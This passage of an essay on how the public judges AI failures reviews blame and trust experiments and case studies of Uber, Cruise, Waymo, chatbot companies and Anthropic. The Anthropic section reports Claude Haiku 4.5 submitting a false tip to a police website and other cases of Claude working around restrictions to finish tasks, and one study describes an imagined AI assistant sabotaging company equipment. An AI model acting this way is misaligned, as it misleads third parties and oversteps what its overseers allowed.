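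Across all the rules, learning about a threshold made a verdict in the victim's favour about four percentage points more likely. This small effect is reassuring, but less so than it looks, because many verdicts already favoured the victim or were too far from the threshold for a small change to reverse them.

### False beliefs about intelligence and minds

Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, found that people expect a more intelligent AI to be morally better. They ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 people, and the participants in the main studies were British. In one study, people read about either an AI or a man that suddenly went from very low to superhuman intelligence, the AI through a breakthrough in machine learning and the man by taking a pill. The researchers told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals,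 whatever they were.

Participants expected the smarter AI to understand morality better, which is reasonable, since understanding takes intelligence. But they also expected it to care more about helping people, avoiding harm and being fair. On a seven-point scale, their rating of its moral motivation rose by about 1.75 points. Their trust in it rose by about 2 points, while their trust in Tom hardly changed.

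Many AI safety researchers think this inference is a mistake. According to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong have defended, an agent at any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. A machine that is very good at persuading people could use that skill to teach them or to defraud them. Some philosophers disagree because they think anyone who fully understands a moral reason will be moved by it.

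A more practical defence of the public is that today's more capable AI models tend to match human moral intuitions better. Myers and Everett accept this but credit it largely to deliberate safety training. People who trust a model because it is clever are therefore roughly right for now, but for a bad reason. They would be wrong about an equally clever model whose developer had skipped safety training.

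In the last study, 365 participants expected greater intelligence to make an AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous, so they were not simply complacent. The studies measured what people expect of an imaginary AI, not how they would judge one that had failed. The belief that intelligence makes an AI more trustworthy is most worrying before a release, when a company that advertises its system's intelligence may also persuade people that the system has good intentions.

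People also misjudge what an AI's mistakes reveal. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the summary of a study in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. They read too much into an AI's failures at tasks humans find easy and its successes at tasks humans find hard. Someone who sees a chatbot get a simple sum wrong may conclude that it can't be trusted with anything harder, although an AI can fail at a task people find easy and still do well at one they find hard.

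This error affects both blame and acceptability. An observer who judges a self-driving car by what humans find difficult will misjudge what the car could have prevented, and may also misjudge its risk, one of the five qualities in Eriksson and colleagues' model.

Blame can also shift from a company to its AI when people see the AI as having a mind. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, told 101 people about a video service whose AI had let a three-year-old watch violent clips. Some read that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and was "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar". They gave the AI 10% of the responsibility and the company 23%. The others, who read about a nameless AI or algorithm, gave it 6% and the company 29%.

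There is weak evidence that a company can reduce its share of the blame by describing its product as humanlike, for example by giving it a name and a hobby. Both differences only just passed a lenient test of significance, and the effect on the company may depend on how people are asked to assign blame. In another of Joo's experiments, 163 people rated each party's fault on a separate scale. A humanlike description raised the AI's rating from 2.4 to 3.0 out of 7, but didn't lower the company's, which was 5.6 without the description and 6.0 with it.

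So people may shift blame from the company to the machine only when they have to divide a fixed total. That is still a concern in court, where jurors often have to assign shares of blame that add up to 100%. But courts don't let jurors assign a share to the AI, and mock jurors who saw more mind in AI barely blamed it more than others did.

### Self-interest

Joo opens with Stanford Medical Center's first plan for distributing Covid vaccines in 2020, which included only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians but did include some administrators and people working remotely. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms", but they had chosen to use the algorithm and had an obvious interest in blaming it.

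Ordinary people may do the same thing. Joo cites experiments by Dong and Bocian, who found that people held an AI responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. In experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, people took more responsibility for a team's discrimination when their partner was an AI than when it was a human colleague. The two results are compatible, because people can shift some blame onto an AI and still shift more onto a colleague.

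Most people who hear about a robotaxi crash were not involved in it, so self-interest biases public surveys less than it biases statements from users and companies. When people do have a stake, it may affect their choices more than their moral judgements. In the 2015 surveys on self-driving cars, for example, people approved of cars they were less willing to buy. Developers would therefore find more self-interest in sales figures than in people's answers about what is right.

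### Judging one system by another

When a state's algorithm miscalculates disability benefits, people become more suspicious of algorithms in other states. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies of this effect, with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. An algorithm had made the real cut, but half the participants read that a person had made the calculation. Participants then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, in Kentucky was to miscalculate. The average rating was 5.3 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person.

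Lack of technical knowledge did not explain the gap, which was about the same size among 202 people who had trained or worked in computing and high tech. In another study, with 502 people, those who did well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms showed as large a gap as those who did badly. Participants thought algorithms resembled one another more than people do, and this belief statistically explained about 70% of the gap. When the researchers told participants that the systems in question had little in common, the gap disappeared.

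Longoni and colleagues consider it unjustified to infer from one government AI system's failure that others are likely to fail, because agencies either build their own systems or buy them from various contractors. The inference is more reasonable for many newer products, which share underlying models. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so a flaw in GPT-4 would have been a good reason to worry about Bing. A developer whose product really is different can say so and expect people to listen, but one whose product uses the same model as the failed product has a reason to keep quiet. The public would therefore be right to be suspicious of a developer that says nothing.

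In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied deliberate wrongdoing instead of errors. Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, who installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. In the first study, with about 720 people, reading about a chatbot made participants think worse of chatbot assistants in general, and reading about a human made them think worse of human assistants in general. The two effects did not differ significantly.

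In the second study, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. They used a seven-point scale for how likely each group was to do various bad things:

| Group rated | After Ezal behaved normally | After Ezal's sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in general (Ezal is an AI) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (Ezal is a human) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

People thought worse of AIs in general after one AI behaved badly, but their opinion of humans in general barely changed after one human did. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and describe people as judging AIs more harshly. That description fits how much opinions changed, but not the opinions people ended up with, since they still thought AIs less likely than humans to do wrong even after the AI's sabotage.

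The larger change may also be reasonable. Suppose someone has dealt with 1,000 people, of whom 100 behaved badly, and with 10 AI systems, of which one did. They expect bad behaviour from 10% of each group. One more bad person raises the figure for humans to 101 in 1,001, still about 10%, while one more bad AI raises the figure for AIs to 2 in 11, or 18%. The person reasoned in the same way both times but started with much less evidence about AI.

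If this explains the result, the effect should shrink as people use more AI systems, but it should persist if people see AIs as all alike, as both research teams suggest. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with light and heavy users. They could also ask the same people again some weeks later, since nobody knows how long the damage to AI's reputation lasts.

### The most recent error

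A developer who surveys people just after a failure may measure little more than their reaction to the news. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the timing of an error affects trust. The 364 participants imagined being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each watched an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was either mild or severe and came at the beginning, the end or a random point.

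Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. One participant who saw the mistake first said their opinion went from "bad AI tool" to "surprisingly really good AI tool" as the correct answers followed.

An ideal judge would ignore the order, because 13 correct answers and one mistake are the same evidence in any sequence. People would have reason to give recent errors more weight if the system had just been updated, but it hadn't changed.

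But the evidence that timing biased the participants is weaker than it looks. The significant differences between particular versions all came from the military story, and all were between a severe mistake at the end and either a mild mistake or no mistake. None was between a severe mistake at the end and the same mistake at the beginning. When the researchers left out the people who saw no mistake, timing still mattered overall, but only just.

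Freel and colleagues measured trust, and the order of events may affect blame less. They also worry that a company that knows about this effect could end a demonstration with easy cases, so that people would trust the system more than they should. A company could use the same knowledge honestly by waiting a few months after a failure before asking the public how strict its safety standard should be.

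### Would anyone else judge better?

Critics of public judgement usually want experts or developers to decide instead, but the public's faults justify this only if experts and developers have fewer of them. The evidence on this is mixed. The technology workers overgeneralised like everyone else. Judges, like the public, considered an injury more serious when a self-driving car caused it. In the train experiment, Chen and Xie found no sign that people who knew more about AI were less affected by the mention of the AI's programmers. Developers know more about their own systems than anyone else, but they also have more to gain from a lenient standard.

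Experts have a clear advantage on matters of fact, such as how often a car crashes or whether two products share a model, but they can pass on what they know. The gap in blame between self-driving cars and taxi drivers closed when people learned more about the crash, and suspicion of other states' algorithms faded when people heard that the systems differed. False beliefs and overgeneralisation are therefore real problems for quick opinion polls, but weaker reasons to ignore people who have been properly briefed.

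More information is less likely to help in the train case, because participants already had all the relevant facts. Their answers changed depending on which facts they had in mind. Discussion might fix this, since in a group of ten somebody will probably mention the programmers whether or not the researchers do. But the participants in all these experiments answered alone, and most took only a few minutes.

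An experiment could test this by telling people the robot story with or without mentioning its engineers. Half of each group would answer at once. The other half would first spend an hour in small discussion groups, where they would hear the best arguments for and against the diversion and question an engineer. If the nine-point gap disappeared among people who had joined the discussions, the wording would have mattered only because people hadn't thought for long. If the gap remained, a developer would have no neutral way to ask the question and would have to defend its choice of wording.

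A study with an 80% chance of detecting that the gap had closed would need about 800 people in each of the four groups, or 3,200 in all. It would need more if people who talked together ended up giving similar answers, because ten people who copy the most confident speaker provide little more evidence than one. To distinguish persuasion from conformity, the researchers should question everyone again, alone, three months later. People who were persuaded by an argument should still be able to give it, while those who only went along with the group would probably have returned to their earlier answers.

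## What public judgement has done to developers after real failures

Blame from survey participants has no direct consequences for a company, but after a real failure, officials may withdraw its permits, families may sue it, and customers may leave. Cruise, Waymo, Character.AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all changed their products or practices since 2023 after failures that became public. The harm ranged from almost nothing to the deaths of teenagers, so comparing these cases may show whether greater harm drew a stronger response.

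### The precedent in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit her. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The backup driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone.

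Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, with two employees in each car, and agreed to sell its self-driving division in 2020. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the backup driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This fits the experiments in which people blamed the human more when a human and a machine both erred, although people would heavily blame a driver for looking at a phone even without that tendency.

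### Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The taxi braked, hit the woman and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

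Much of the anger that followed was about what Cruise had said. Its staff met officials the next day and played them a video of the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said the video it saw ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings, but nobody had pointed it out to the officials. Cruise had meant to let officials see the dragging in the video without describing it to them, but a poor internet connection had probably kept some of them from seeing it properly. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive the officials.

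On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe enough for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless rides in every city and recalled 950 cars to change what the software does after a crash. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other leaders and about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

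The recall directly addressed the harm, because the new software would keep a car still after a crash like this one. The suspension went much further, since it also stopped all the trips on which the fault would never have mattered. But the DMV had reasons for concern beyond this crash. Cruise's cars had been obstructing San Francisco's fire crews for months, and in August the DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine.

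### Waymo

Waymo, which ran a rival service in San Francisco, kept its permits. Its first big embarrassment there came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and Waymo's cars blocked junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. During the power cut, these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo's fix was modest, roughly in proportion to the harm. It gave the cars' software information about power cuts, so that they could cross with less hesitation, and revised its emergency procedures.

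Waymo's trouble on freeways was more serious. In May 2026 a passenger wrote online that a Waymo had "blasted through cones" in a construction zone and sped away from the police, leaving the passenger feeling "utterly helpless" (quoted in Barmann, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026). Waymo paused freeway rides in several cities that month. In June it recalled nearly its whole US fleet (3,871 cars, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*). ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that its cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times.

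By the end of July Waymo had updated the software and was ready to return to Bay Area freeways. In August a California regulator let it expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). At that point a developer could reasonably have concluded that officials would forgive a failure if the company paused and fixed the problem before returning.

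But the fix didn't work well enough. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to overtake highway police who were slowing the traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a video of this spread widely. On 11 November the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, but the order didn't become public until the 17th.

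The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the main reason was that the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo referred to "recent freeway construction zone encounters", as quoted in KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), and pointed out that there had been no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

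*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two more recalls that Waymo has since filed, each of which appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a problem Waymo had fixed before filing the recall. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November, Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a lasting fix. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them return, and has given no date.

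The DMV could already see a risk of injury, and waiting for the first one would have meant ignoring that risk. Nobody was injured, so the DMV overreacted only if past injuries are all that count. The recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, or about two a week. If, to take an invented figure, one in 100 such incidents seriously injured a worker, the fleet would seriously injure about one worker a year, and more as it grew.

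Waymo's low crash rates are a weaker defence here than elsewhere, because its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The order was also fairly narrow, since it let Waymo keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets, where the evidence for its safety is best. The ban could still cause some harm if passengers switch to human-driven cars for freeway trips, but nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether it does.

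Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymos on 9 November. Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the agency is examining whether a 2025 software recall was effective.

People have also condemned Waymo for a crash that its software didn't cause. On 27 June 2026, one of its cars hit a motorcyclist at low speed on the Old Kent Road in London. Someone posted a photograph, and many people took it as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous. Waymo told the journalist O'Malley (2026), who writes the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, that an employee had been driving the car manually. Some commenters doubted this even after O'Malley posted Waymo's statement.

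O'Malley favours self-driving cars and chose which replies to show, so the episode is weak evidence of what Londoners in general thought. But it illustrates the first hours after a crash, when people know very little and, according to the experiments, judge the machine most harshly. The episode also gave Waymo nothing to repair in its software, so a developer that changed its driving software to satisfy these critics would have been fixing the wrong thing.

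### Chatbots and teenagers

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death.

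The families mostly condemned how the companies had designed their products. In her lawsuit, Garcia accused Character.AI of drawing a child into an emotional and sexual relationship with software that posed as a person. Under the path model of blame, this accusation is more serious than a complaint about one bad answer, because a company designs its product intentionally and then has to defend its reasons.

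Both companies announced changes soon after public events:

| When | Public event | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sued Character.AI | On the same day, announced pop-ups pointing users to a crisis line, and clearer reminders that the characters are not people |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sued Character.AI | Within days, announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers |
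| August 2025 | Raine's parents sued OpenAI | Within five weeks, released parental controls, with alerts to parents if a teenager seems to be in acute distress |
| September and October 2025 | A federal inquiry into companion chatbots, a California law and a Senate bill | Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |

OpenAI also began to estimate users' ages in January 2026, so that it could apply stricter settings to accounts that probably belonged to minors.

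Character.AI announced its first changes eight months after Setzer died, on the day that Garcia sued, which suggests that lawsuits and publicity mattered. But their effect was probably smaller than the timing implies. A company can't build a separate model for teenagers in a few days, so Character.AI must have been working on one before the Texas families sued. Their lawsuit may have affected only when the company announced the model.

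It's harder to say whether the changes matched the size of the harm, because nobody knows how large it was. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been suicidal without ChatGPT. Some may have found help through it, and others may have got worse. Researchers can't measure the net effect without knowing what happens to similar people who turn to a friend, a search engine or nobody, and no such baseline exists.

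The changes favoured the young, whose deaths got most of the attention. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Four concerned suicides, and three of the four people who died were adults, whom parental controls would not have protected. There are good reasons to start with children, who are less able to judge what a chatbot tells them. But a developer that wanted to prevent as many deaths as possible would also have asked how many of the people at risk were over 18.

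OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid bypassing its safety measures. Mock jurors sometimes shifted blame from an AI to the victim, and OpenAI is asking real jurors to do the same. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided how much they were at fault.

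### Claude's false tip

On 18 July 2026 one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and indicated that it might have information about one of them, although it had none. Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached the police.

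The police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, emphasises that they had not heard for months, and The Business Times reported that they called the delay "unacceptable". They also objected to the tip itself. In their statement, they mentioned grieving families and told technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

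Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October. The account described other cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, mostly by working around a restriction when it could not finish a task. Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make this less likely, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

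The suspension was a big response to one form that ended up in a spam folder, but it was reasonable given the behaviour behind it. A model that will send one false tip can send thousands, and some of those might get past a spam filter and waste detectives' time. One drawback is that a model tested without access to real websites may behave differently once it has access.

Anthropic announced these measures in the same report that disclosed the incidents, so the police can't have caused the measures by criticising the company in public. Anthropic may have expected criticism and acted early to soften it. It may also just have thought the tests were unsafe.

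### Do people condemn concealment more than the error?

In the cases of Cruise and the false tip, officials criticised both the failure and how the company reported it. This suggests that people may condemn concealment and delay more than the original error. If so, a developer can limit blame more by reporting a failure quickly than by making it slightly less harmful.

To test this, we need cases in which a company was open about a serious failure, or in which something other than secrecy could explain a harsh response. One useful comparison is a crash in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries. Waymo said it contacted the federal road safety agency the same day.

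| Case | Worst injury | Concealment or delay | Same failure after an earlier fix | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Death | None known | No | Arizona suspended tests after 8 days |
| Cruise | Severe | Officials not told of the dragging | No | California suspended permits after 22 days |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | Minor | None known | No | Federal investigation, service continued |
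| Waymo, freeways, November 2026 | None | None known | Yes | California banned freeway driving after 6 days |
| Claude's false tip | None | Police told after 81 days | No | Police criticism |

The Cruise and Santa Monica crashes fit the hypothesis. Both companies' cars injured a pedestrian, and California punished Cruise, which had been less open. But Cruise's victim was also much more badly hurt, and its car made things worse after the crash. The Uber case is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, because Arizona acted faster against Uber than California did against Cruise, although nobody accused Uber of hiding the crash. The freeway ban is too, because California acted when Waymo had hurt nobody and, as far as is known, hidden nothing.

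The timing also doesn't show why the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. The DMV learned at about the same time that the crash was worse than it had thought and that Cruise had not disclosed this. Either discovery could have led to the suspension.

Cruise's fines look like better evidence, but the company reportedly paid the injured woman roughly four to six times as much as it paid in fines. It paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency over incomplete crash reports, $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and $112,500 to a California regulator for withholding information. These penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were all for what Cruise had reported, not for the crash. The woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million.

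The crash was an accident, but omitting the dragging from a briefing looks deliberate. Someone might therefore call the omission wrong and the crash terrible but not wrong, and still think the crash mattered more.

A broader hypothesis fits the table better. Officials seem to respond most strongly when a failure gives them reason to doubt what the company will do next. Concealment does this, and so does a failure that recurs after the company said it had fixed it. In November the DMV stressed that Waymo's cars had entered a construction zone despite earlier corrections. The school bus inquiry concerned a repair that may not have worked. The hypothesis still doesn't explain Uber very well, unless a death is enough to make officials doubt everything else. It also comes from these same few cases, so they can't be used to test it.

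People who care only about measured harm also have a reason to punish concealment, because regulators get much of their crash data from the companies. Suppose a fleet crashes 1.5 times as often as human drivers but its owner hides half of its crashes. The fleet will appear safer than human drivers, at 0.75 times their crash rate, and a regulator that trusts the data will let a dangerous fleet grow.

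Punishing disclosure is a different matter. A developer that cares only about its costs will disclose a failure if the chance that somebody else will discover it is higher than this:

**break-even chance of discovery = cost of disclosing ÷ cost of being caught hiding it**

If a company loses 10 units of money and reputation by disclosing a failure, and 40 by being caught hiding it, it does better to disclose when the chance of discovery is above 25%. If harsh criticism of late disclosure raises the first loss to 30 units, the threshold rises to 75%. In Philadelphia, the police had not noticed the tip, and it is hard to see how anyone outside Anthropic would have traced it, so a company concerned only with avoiding blame would have kept quiet.

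The police were still entitled to complain about an 81-day wait. Anthropic may have taken some of that time to notice the tip, which would be a failure of monitoring, not candour. Critics can avoid discouraging disclosure by blaming a company less when it comes forward late than when somebody else finds out. There is some evidence that people do this. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The effects of stealing thunder in criminal and civil trials*, found that mock jurors held damaging information against a party less when that party's own side revealed it first.

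### Anger, regulators, lawsuits and money

General Motors said it ended Cruise because expanding the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. Public anger may also have contributed, since losing its permits set Cruise back by more than a year while Waymo kept growing. Waymo's survival is evidence against the idea that people in San Francisco were simply too angry at robotaxis to allow any. Residents saw both companies' cars every day, but officials treated the two companies differently.

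Regulators put pressure on developers separately from the public, even when a viral video comes first. Two days before the DMV ordered Waymo off the freeways, Waymo's cars had three more closed-lane incidents, so the DMV might have issued the same order even if nobody had filmed the car on Interstate 280. Waymo said that it "took public feedback seriously" while working on fixes, but any company would say this, and it doesn't show what Waymo would have done without the feedback.

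Lawsuits can change a company's behaviour without much public anger. Once a company knows about a defect, each further accident increases its legal risk, as Tesla found in Benavides v. Tesla. Waymo therefore had a legal reason to take its cars off freeways outside California, even though no regulator there had told it to. It also had a simpler reason, because a car that drives into a construction zone in California may well do the same in Arizona.

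Commercial motives probably made some changes easier. Character.AI said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, so it could ban them from open-ended chat and keep most of its business. Placing the same limits on adults would have put much more of that business at risk. A developer may therefore make the changes that angry people ask for when they are cheap and resist when they are expensive. An outsider who sees only the cheap changes will overestimate how much public anger influences developers.

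There is also little direct evidence of what the public thought in any of these cases. Most of it comes from lawsuits, official statements, headlines and posts that spread because they were striking. The people who replied to the Old Kent Road photograph were not a representative sample of the public. Police officers and regulators speak for institutions, and may be calmer or angrier than the people they serve.

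The cases are also famous because people reacted to them. Finding out how often public judgement changes developers would require a list of failures compiled by someone who didn't know which ones had caused an outcry. The list would have to include the many failures that are unknown outside the company, as the Philadelphia tip was until October.
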